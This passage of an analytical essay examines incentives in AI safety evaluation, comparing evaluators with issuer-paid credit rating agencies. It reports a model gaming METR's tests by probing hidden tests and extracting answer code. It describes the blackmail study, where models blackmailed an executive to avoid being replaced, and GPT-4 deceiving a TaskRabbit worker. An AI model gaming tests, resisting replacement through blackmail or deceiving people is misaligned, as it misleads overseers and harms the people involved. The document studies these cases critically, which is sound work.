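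If the model wasn't ready for general release, withholding it cost Anthropic nothing. Suppose selling it to everyone would have earned Anthropic an extra $1 billion a month. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, so the two-month delay would have cost about $2 billion. But if Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve the public until June, the delay cost it no sales, and it got the publicity either way. We know the model worked in April because partners were using it, but we don't know whether Anthropic could have served millions of customers then. Records of its computing capacity would be the most useful evidence.

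OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after publishing a warning about it. If OpenAI had planned to launch in August, the warning came with a real sacrifice, because the launch was delayed. If it had always planned to launch in September, the warning mostly served as early publicity.

Companies also risk attracting scrutiny from regulators. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents, including some about safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).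 Anthropic said the inquiry could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

This is evidence that safety disclosures can hurt the companies that make them, but it does little to refute the marketing charge. The FTC was asking about safety incidents, and hardly anyone claims that companies publish those to attract customers. The break-ins might have drawn the agency's attention even without the companies' own reports, since Hugging Face had announced the attack on it before OpenAI did. A consequence in October is evidence of Anthropic's motives in April only if Anthropic expected it.

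## How audience demand changes what is emphasised

METR and most of the academics and government researchers who test models have no model to sell, but they still need people to read their work. Donors want evidence that an evaluator is worth funding, and few policymakers or journalists have time for a 90-page report. These readers resemble the buyer in Milgrom's theory who can take in only a few facts, so a single number or a striking story reaches more of them than a careful list of results. Evaluators therefore have a reason to lead with a number or story, even if they don't care which company benefits.

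### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different numbers from the same runs. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, but Sol often cheated. On one task it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would mark its work, and on another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

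METR calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring these attempts. For each result, the table's last column gives an invented headline that a writer could have drawn from it.

| Scoring of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | OpenAI's new model trails Anthropic's |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | OpenAI leaps far ahead of its rivals |
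| Success | More than 270 hours | None given | AI can now do seven weeks' work |

The comparison with Anthropic comes from The Decoder's article *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, which gives Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as at least 16 hours.

The rule for scoring cheating can substantially change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds in two without cheating, fails in three without cheating and cheats in the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are dropped (two out of five) and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so only that rule puts tasks of this length within the model's time horizon.

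None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so scoring cheating as failure can understate its ability, while scoring it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

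The confidence intervals undermine all three headlines. The interval for the lowest estimate includes 16 hours, so Sol may not trail Mythos Preview. The interval for the middle estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. The two intervals overlap between 13 and 40 hours, and a true value of 20 hours, for example, would make Sol an unremarkable step forward. That would fit METR's overall judgement, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

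### How the press reported Sol

Several news outlets handled this better than their incentives would suggest. R&D World, a trade publication, printed all three estimates, along with the widest interval and METR's disclaimer. eWeek (2026), a technology news site, explained that a time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running. The Decoder gave only the 11.3-hour and 270-hour estimates, without intervals, but reported that METR trusted neither. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translated 270 hours into nearly seven working weeks, then compared METR's test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they wear boots.

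The cheating was a better story than any of the numbers, and some coverage left out METR's caveats about it. Transformer quoted METR as finding more cheating than in "any public model we have evaluated", but omitted the rest of the sentence, which limited the comparison to models METR had tested with the same agent software. METR also warned that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which eWeek reported and Transformer didn't.

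The Chinese article *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (凤凰网, 2026) called the episode a cheating scandal in its headline. It made the common mistake of describing the time horizon as the number of hours a model can work without human help, and it merged METR's two intervals into one, from 5 to 11,400 hours.

Wording also affected how alarming Sol's behaviour outside METR's tests sounded. OpenAI found that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of a sample of real coding tasks, and called the absolute number low. Transformer reported the same rate as 1 in 400. The rate is easier to judge in terms of daily use. A team that gave the model 100 similar coding tasks a day would see a case about every four days.

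### The graph that made the number famous

People wanted a time horizon for Sol because METR's graph of earlier results had become one of the best-known in AI. METR published the original in March 2025 and reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argued that METR could have led with a much less exciting result. No model had succeeded on more than 30% of the "messiest" half of the tasks, which most resemble real work. Witkin thought a graph of those results would not have had the same impact. METR had published that breakdown too, so the complaint here was about emphasis. One reader replied that the graph was clearly somewhat informative, and that critics should predict how far the trend would extend to other work. Another thought the exponential growth mattered more than the exact hours. Both replies have some force, because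 a low success rate at one moment doesn't show how fast the rate is rising.

Despite its fame, the graph was also based on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, so each task made up about 7% of the evidence there. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that different conventions for timing the human workers could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. A factor of 1.25 would change Sol's time horizon from 11.3 hours to about 9 or 14.

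Much of the exaggeration came from readers. Marcus noted in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper didn't claim to cover tasks in general, but that posts on social media treated it as if it did. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted Sydney Von Arx, of METR's technical staff, warning that people were "reading too much into the graph".

METR published its next big update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026, and warned in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update included tasks that need judgement, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gave this weakness as much prominence as the gains, so a nuanced result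 can still make a headline.

However, the same article simplified METR's study of Anthropic, describing it as a claim that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. According to Mowshowitz, the doubling applied to progress as a whole, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. If AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.6. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence left readers with little to remember except the number.

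### How METR chooses a headline

In its August 2025 notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) explained how it chose a headline for a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards still thought it had. METR could lead with either the slowdown or the developers' mistaken belief.

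The evidence that developers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed was stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but was nowhere near what the developers had predicted. METR also suspected that AI might not slow people down in other kinds of work, or once models improved. But many of its staff believed that AI was advancing quickly, and if they were wrong, playing down a result that didn't fit this view would mislead readers. METR considered reporting the data without an interpretation, but thought that rushed readers would misinterpret it. It decided to lead with the slowdown.

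METR then tried to make the result hard to misread. It expected people to share the main chart without the paper, so it described the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the scale of the study in the chart's title and subtitle. It tries to write the most accurate summary it can at every length, from one sentence upwards, because otherwise somebody who knows less will write the short version. METR also tries to avoid seeking clicks at the expense of understanding, or designing evaluations it doesn't find meaningful just to provoke strong emotions.

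METR publicised the slowdown even though it was an awkward result. It seemed to conflict with METR's famous graph, and donors worried about rapid AI progress probably didn't expect it. But the example doesn't show METR giving up attention for accuracy, because the slowdown was also the more newsworthy headline, and the account of METR's motives comes from METR itself.

### The blackmail study

A striking story can spread even further than a number. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several companies. Each model played an email assistant at an invented company. It learned from emails that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had opposing goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of its 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and GPT-4o in 15%. Anthropic sells models, but the charge that safety evaluations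 are marketing has less force here because few customers want a model that blackmails people.

The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off harmless alternatives, for example by implying that employees had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

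Anthropic said near the top of the study that it had left the models no other way to meet their goals and that it knew of no real cases. Near the end, it added that putting the important clues so close together might have encouraged the models to use them, and that it didn't expect such scenarios to be common.

Another result shows how much the 96% depended on the prompt. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It stated that it was in 64.8% of runs, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. The two groups together give a blackmail rate across all runs of

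(0.648 × 0.065) + (0.214 × 0.551) ≈ 16%

In the other 13.8% of runs, the model didn't state whether the situation was real. Even if it blackmailed in all of them, the total blackmail rate would be only 30%. But this is not very reassuring, because the model behaved worse when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic cautioned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it believes.

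Some coverage included the study's main limitation, that Anthropic had forced models to choose between failure and harm. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation of this. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* put the condition in its headline, but also used the subheading "Murder in the Server Room". In that part of the study, models could let a fictional executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, a setup Anthropic called "extremely contrived".

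The Jerusalem Post later reported misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The figure was the share of runs in one scenario, for the models that did worst. Readers of the article would think that nearly every scenario Anthropic tested led to misconduct.

Anthropic also simplified its own findings. In an announcement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the company attributed the blackmail to "deliberate strategic reasoning" and ruled out confusion or error. In the full study, it was less sure about runs with no goal conflict, where it couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the setup. In a follow-up, Anthropic stated before the introduction that its new results were "not real-world incidents" but early warning signs.

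### Whether research on scheming relies on anecdotes

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think the problem starts before the press gets involved. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examined research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's makers didn't intend. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The chimp Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimp and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

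Their main AI example is a story from GPT-4's system card. The model deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The full transcript isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

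Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a menacing plot can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better, and wavers between them. They consider this formally equivalent to many findings about models that resist being shut down, but nobody would report it as a threat to humanity. They similarly criticise the blackmail study, which they think provides little evidence of how often models would resort to blackmail in less contrived situations.

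Anthropic's control runs address part of this criticism. They show that the threat or the conflict over goals triggered the blackmail, but they don't measure how often models encounter such triggers in ordinary work.

A more general reply is that one example proves that something can happen, which is what matters for worst-case risks. If a model does something terrible in one task out of 1,000, a test of 100 tasks will miss it about 90% of the time, so it would be foolish to ignore a single case found by accident. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal possible dangers, but argue that researchers must then repeat the test to learn whether the behaviour is a tendency or a fluke. They also concede that models improve so quickly that waiting for every control could make a study much less useful, though they think the field puts too much weight on speed.

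High stakes can justify government precautions against a danger that researchers haven't firmly established, but they shouldn't change how researchers describe the evidence. Summerfield and colleagues argue that judging evidence by how much its conclusion matters leads to groupthink, and that unreliable work damages the whole field's credibility. The break-ins of summer 2026 have since provided real cases of models doing serious harm during tests. They didn't involve blackmail and don't settle whether models scheme, but concern about dangerous behaviour now depends less on invented scenarios.

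### Whether coverage changes what evaluators publish

METR says it added more context to the main chart of its developer study after reviewing reactions to its time-horizon paper and finding that many people had applied that paper's result to all tasks. Neither METR's notes nor the critique by Summerfield and colleagues includes a measurement of whether press coverage changes what evaluators publish next.

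A researcher could look for the opposite effect in which models METR chooses to measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. METR might measure likely record-breakers first if it wanted attention, but it would also do so if it cared only about safety, since the most capable models are probably the most dangerous. A more informative test would give people undated METR summaries from before and after the graph became famous and ask them to compare the strength of each summary's wording with the evidence behind it.

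## What credit ratings show about judges chosen by the judged

AI evaluators have too short a record for anyone to measure how much their dependence on AI companies changes what they publish. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, have a much longer record. Since the 1970s, the borrower has usually chosen and paid the agency, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Economists can compare the ratings with how the bonds later performed, so they can test for effects that people studying AI evaluation mostly have to infer from motive.

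### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals. The firms that became Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch also sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds.

Nobody has firmly established why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. *The Credit Rating Agencies* (White, 2010) lists four possible reasons. Investors could now photocopy a friend's ratings manual instead of buying one. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had frightened the bond market, so issuers wanted agencies to vouch for them, although White notes that it should also have made investors more willing to pay for ratings. Regulators had barred banks from holding speculative bonds since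 1936, so issuers needed a good rating to sell to banks. Finally, a business that sells information can often charge either side of the market, as newspapers do with readers and advertisers, and may switch between them for no deep reason.

Anyone can read a published AI safety evaluation for free, so readers have little reason to pay for one, just as investors have little reason to pay for credit ratings they can photocopy. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) shows that charging investors is efficient if the agency can stop people from using ratings without paying, but not otherwise. If readers don't pay for safety evaluations, someone else has to, and the company being evaluated is the obvious candidate.

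Letting issuers pay for their own ratings can inflate those ratings in two ways. An agency may give a client a higher rating than it believes is right, which economists call catering. Or the client may approach several agencies and publish only the best rating, which is called ratings shopping. Unlike catering, shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

### Shopping among honest raters

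Suppose two agencies rate the same bond. Both are honest and right on average, but each makes an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The issuer sees both ratings and publishes the higher one.

The gap between the two ratings has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The average size of a normally distributed gap is about 0.80 of its standard deviation, which here is 1.13 points. The midpoint between the ratings is right on average, and the higher rating is half the gap above it. The published rating is therefore too high by

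1.13 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.56 points

on average, though nobody has lied. With three agencies the bias is 0.85. The table also shows what happens if the bond is harder to judge and the errors are twice as large.

| Ratings the issuer can choose from | Average bias, error of 1 point | Average bias, error of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 |

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this mechanism. Honest agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by asking a second one, but their estimates vary more for a complex bond, and the most favourable estimate is further from the truth. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, summarise the result as more shopping and a systematic bias in published ratings as products get more complex. White concludes that the conflict of interest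 comes, in an important sense, from the issuer's power to choose the rater.

Investors who know that the issuer consulted two agencies can subtract 0.56 points from the rating. This removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information, so the corrected rating still has a typical error of about 0.83 points, compared with 0.71 for the average of both ratings. Investors who believe that the issuer consulted only one agency won't subtract anything.

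### When reputation keeps a rater honest

Rating agencies accused of catering to issuers can reply that nobody will pay for their ratings once investors stop believing them. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010, a working version of an article published in 2012) shows when this defence holds.

In the model, an agency privately learns something about an investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it chooses to publish the rating, and no issuer buys a bad one, so the agency earns its fee only by proposing a good one. If the agency inflates the rating and the investment later defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore compares the fee with the future profits it would lose, multiplied by the chance of being caught.

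Suppose the fee is $400,000 and the agency's future profits are worth $20 million. If an inflated rating has a 5% chance of being exposed, lying costs the agency $1 million on average, more than the fee, so it stays honest. In a boom, when few investments fail, that chance might drop to 1%. Lying then costs only $200,000 on average, so the agency inflates the rating.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, some investors take ratings at face value. The more of them there are, the more an issuer will pay for a good rating, and the more tempted agencies are to inflate ratings. Agencies are also more likely to do this for clients who bring them a lot of business. A second agency could give investors more information, but it often makes the market less efficient because issuers can shop for the better rating.

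White thinks concern for reputation restrained the rating agencies for about three decades. There were thousands of bond issuers, so no single one could threaten an agency by leaving, and ordinary companies and governments were transparent enough for others to notice an obviously wrong rating. The main complaint in the 1990s was that agencies were too harsh. Both protections were weaker in the market for mortgage-backed bonds. Bolton and colleagues cite a finding by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US markets regulator, that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage deals.

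### Standard & Poor's changes its customers

The cleanest evidence on the effect of who pays comes from the rating agencies' switch from charging investors to charging issuers. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years they rated the same bonds for different customers.

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while it charged investors, but after it began charging issuers in 1974, they rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's did not change its business model that year, so a general shift in the bond market can't easily explain why S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's.

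In an earlier summary covering bonds issued from 1971 to 1978, Jiang and colleagues (2011) put the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The higher ratings cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it could expect a higher fee or where the borrower's credit was weaker. This pattern matters because a rise alone could mean that S&P had been too harsh before. An agency correcting general harshness would have had reason to raise its other ratings too. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing how a judge responds when only its incentive changes, although the effect was modest and the evidence comes from one switch by one agency, half a century ago.

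### Competition from Fitch

Politicians often suggest more competition between rating agencies as a way to improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, so they could check whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition.

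Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded and predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high, and a ratio of 1 would mean that both groups were equally likely to default.

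Becker and Milbourn concluded that competition had probably made a good reputation less valuable. Shopping for ratings couldn't explain the result, because S&P and Moody's rate practically every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. They can do this because companies publish their accounts.

However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, so the dispute is over whether they succeeded. Other evidence is also mixed. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of insurers in which ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that, between 2000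 and 2016, S&P and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

We can be fairly confident that S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay, and much less confident about what an extra competitor does.

### Structured debt before 2008

The worst failures involved collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. The top slice gets paid first, so it can earn the highest rating, AAA, even if much of the pool is risky. The rating agency decides how big that slice can be, and a larger one is worth more to the bank.

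Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings one top agency gave 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's own model. The agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its model did. In a draft with the same title, Griffin and Tang (2009) found that 84% of these adjustments were upward and that they added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA slice on average. The agency raised the slice from 42.6% of the deal to 69.4% for the fifth of CDOs with the smallest AAA slices under the model, but barely changed it for the fifth with the largest.

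An agency might have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that these didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, the opposite of what we'd expect if analysts had been adding useful information. And 91.2% of CDOs rated AAA before April 2007 met only the agency's standard for AA, the next category down. Allowing for both problems, the average AAA slice had the protection of a BBB one, three categories lower.

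This is strong evidence that the ratings were too high, but weaker evidence that fees were the reason, because there was no unpaid agency rating the same deals. White (2009), in *Statement of Lawrence J. White*, told the US Senate that the agencies were far from alone in believing that house prices could only rise. That belief could explain mistakes inside the models, but it explains adjustments beyond them less well. The written record contains little evidence about motive. According to the 2009 draft, an SEC examination of more than two million emails found only a few embarrassing ones, including an analyst's remark that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

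*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) looked more closely at motive by comparing Moody's and S&P. Slices rated AAA by both agencies defaulted more often than slices rated AAA by only one. If the agencies had been honest and issuers had only been shopping for ratings, the slices with two AAA ratings should have been safer. Investors believed they were, and accepted lower interest on them.

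Griffin and colleagues also had both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30.3% on average, yet they usually agreed on the final rating. When Moody's model allowed a ten percent larger AAA slice than S&P's, S&P adjusted its result upward by about seven percent. When S&P's assumptions were more lenient, Moody's adjusted by about 3.5 percent. Each agency seems to have moved towards its laxer rival, which looks like catering to issuers who could shop elsewhere for ratings. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and got the AAA ratings there.

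The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, defended the issuer-pays model in 2020 by pointing out that higher-rated mortgage securities and CDOs still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones. But ratings can be in the right order and still all be too high. The correct order would have been little help to an investor who bought a AAA slice because it was supposed to be nearly riskless.

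### What changed after 2008

In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three big rating agencies under which issuers would pay up front, whatever the rating. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, because it no longer has to propose a good one to earn its fee. But upfront payment doesn't stop an issuer from collecting several ratings and hiding the bad ones. To prevent this, Bolton and colleagues recommended requiring agencies to disclose every rating an issuer had requested. They also warned that an agency that has already been paid might work less hard to be accurate.

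The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the crisis, called for public disclosure of requests for ratings. Before the act, a bank could pay a small fee to break its contract with an agency and keep the preliminary rating secret. Disclosure can't catch all ratings shopping, though, because a bank could shop without making a request. According to Griffin and Tang's draft, banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before asking for it.

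Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, roughly as White had recommended. He argued that regulators had given three companies' opinions the force of law, so any mistake by those companies would spread through the whole financial system.

After the reforms, issuers could still choose their rating agency. In December 2012 the SEC published a study of a system for assigning raters, but Griffin and colleagues wrote a few months later that some observers expected little to come of it. SEC advisory committees were still reviewing the issuer-pays model in 2020. The study of government debt nevertheless provides some evidence that supervision helps, as it found that regulatory pressure weakened agencies' tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

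Having investors pay for ratings might not have solved the problem anyway, because they can also have reasons to want inaccurate ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want to hold risky, high-yielding bonds without the extra capital that regulators require for them, and a generous rating lets them do so.

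### Access instead of a fee

In the model by Bolton and colleagues, the fee matters only because a rating agency loses it by displeasing the client. The risk of losing future access could have the same effect on AI evaluators, even those like METR that, unlike credit rating agencies, refuse payment from the companies they evaluate.

Access is probably a weaker temptation than money in one respect. A rating agency could spend the fee from an inflated rating on anything. Access to an unreleased model is useful to an evaluator largely because it lets the evaluator report findings that people will believe, so an evaluator that gives up its credibility to keep its access loses much of the benefit. The evaluator also gets access before it writes the report, somewhat like a fee paid in advance.

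The problem is worse when there are few clients, because each one matters more. An agency with a thousand equal clients loses 0.1% of its business if one leaves. The 12 arrangers in the SEC's sample each brought about 7% on average. METR's Frontier Risk Report covered four companies, so losing one would have removed a quarter of the companies in it. White's first explanation for why reputation worked, that no single issuer mattered much, therefore doesn't apply to AI.

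### Who can shop for a safety verdict

Ratings shopping requires several judges who answer the same question. AI evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio mostly specialise in different dangers, so a company rarely has two outside verdicts on one danger to choose between. Ratings shopping is therefore mostly a future risk in AI evaluation. It will become more relevant if the outside auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire by the end of December 2026 compete to answer the same question.

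AI companies can already do something close to ratings shopping, however. Participants in METR's Frontier Risk Report could withdraw silently, much as an issuer in the ratings model sees the proposed rating and then decides whether to publish it. A company can also run public benchmarks itself before inviting an evaluator, as banks ran the rating agencies' software themselves.

A company has even more choice among its own tests, since outsiders have no full list of them. If it ran ten equally good versions of a test and reported only the mildest result, that result would be biased by 1.54 standard deviations, as in the table. Nobody has shown that a leading company does this on purpose. But someone who drops the alarming runs because they sincerely think those runs were flukes would produce the same bias.

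Ratings shopping doesn't affect corporate bonds because agencies can rate them without being asked. Whether the same is true of AI models depends on when they are tested. Before launch, a closed model is like a CDO because outsiders can't judge it without information from the seller. After launch, it is more like an ordinary bond, though outsiders still can't see everything the company can. METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models were equivalent to unsolicited ratings.

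In the model of Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2011), harsh unsolicited ratings improve an agency's reputation by showing that it resists inflating ratings. They also let it charge more, because issuers fear what it will publish if they don't pay. A commercial evaluator that sells testing to the AI companies it also criticises would get both benefits, while one that takes no fees from them would get only the first. Readers should therefore be more careful with the commercial evaluator's unsolicited reports.

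### Defaults and catastrophes

The ratings research depends on defaults, and Becker and Milbourn could compare 7.7 with 2.2 only because many firms had failed to pay. They still describe the feedback as slow and imprecise, since bonds often mature ten or twenty years after companies sell them.

Claims about catastrophic risk are far harder to check. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 bonds a 0.1% chance of default and the true figure is 1%. It should expect one default and will see about ten, which is hard to explain away. Now suppose an evaluator gives 50 AI models a 0.1% chance each of causing a catastrophe, and again the true figure is 1%. The chance that nothing happens is

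0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

and it would have been 95% if the evaluator had been right. A reader who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would see 50 models come and go without a catastrophe and still put the chance of the higher figure at 39%.

In the ratings model, an agency stays honest because it may be caught. If the chance of exposure is close to zero, even a very valuable reputation can't keep it honest. The most serious way in which AI may be worse than the bond market is that if the evaluator is wrong and the catastrophe happens, learning about the mistake may not help anyone much.

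Market prices provide a second check on bond ratings. *Credit Ratings and Market Information* (Piccolo and Shapiro, 2022) shows in a model that trading in credit risk gives agencies more reason to rate accurately, because prices make rating errors easier to see without waiting for a default. No comparable market prices the chance that a particular AI model causes a catastrophe.

The difference is smaller for more modest claims. Outsiders can often test within days of a launch whether a model refuses dangerous requests or how well it writes exploits. Accidents also let people check claims, as when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into real systems in 2026 and people could compare the companies' reassurances with what had happened. New AI models also replace old ones within months, whereas bonds last for decades, so an evaluator's smaller mistakes may come out sooner than a rating agency's.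 Reputation should therefore discipline evaluators' judgments of ordinary misbehaviour more than their judgments of the rare disasters that people most want them to assess.

### Ratings required by law

From the 1930s, rules required many American institutions to hold bonds with good ratings, whether or not they trusted the agencies. This kept demand for high ratings strong even when the ratings were unreliable. In Fazeli's view, such rules encourage inflated ratings no matter who pays for them.

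An AI company generally doesn't need a good grade from an outside evaluator to sell a model, and sceptical customers can ignore the report. This removes one source of pressure on evaluators to be lenient. But a company that expects a bad report can often decline to be evaluated, whereas an unrated bond was shut out of much of the market. Voluntary evaluation should therefore lead to fewer bought favourable reports than credit rating did, but more cases where no report exists.

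People may also treat a report as official even if nobody has given it that status. S&P printed a warning under its ratings that users "should not rely on any credit rating" when investing, while regulators forced banks to rely on them. Anthropic likewise cited METR's findings as support despite METR's caveat about what it had checked for Claude Mythos 5.1. If governments start attaching legal consequences to such reports, disclaimers will matter even less.

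### Companies that rate themselves

Most AI safety evaluation is less independent than issuer-pays credit rating, because companies judge their own models and outsiders check only some of the work. It is as if a borrower rated its own bonds and asked an agency to review part of its reasoning. For many of the dangers that companies now assess alone, an outside evaluator would be an improvement, even if the company paid it.

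It would also be harder to catch an AI company inflating its own grade. Griffin and Tang could measure a rating agency's adjustments by comparing its final ratings with the numbers its model produced. When Anthropic called a high score on influence campaigns inconclusive, or OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, there was no agreed formula to compare those judgements with. Researchers would need companies to fix the rule that turns scores into a verdict before testing, and then publish both the scores and the verdict. They would also need many cases. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs, and the leading AI companies together release far fewer major models than that in a year.

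## Rules on timing, choice of auditor and content

After the 2008 crisis, US regulators still let bond issuers choose their rating agencies, so the history of credit ratings can't show how evaluators behave when the organisations they evaluate lose that choice. An experiment with pollution auditors in India provides that evidence. Drug trials provide some weaker evidence about another remedy, requiring researchers to declare their tests in advance.

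### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to submit an outside environmental audit every year, and the factory normally hires and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, got a package of four changes:

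- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the work should have cost, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

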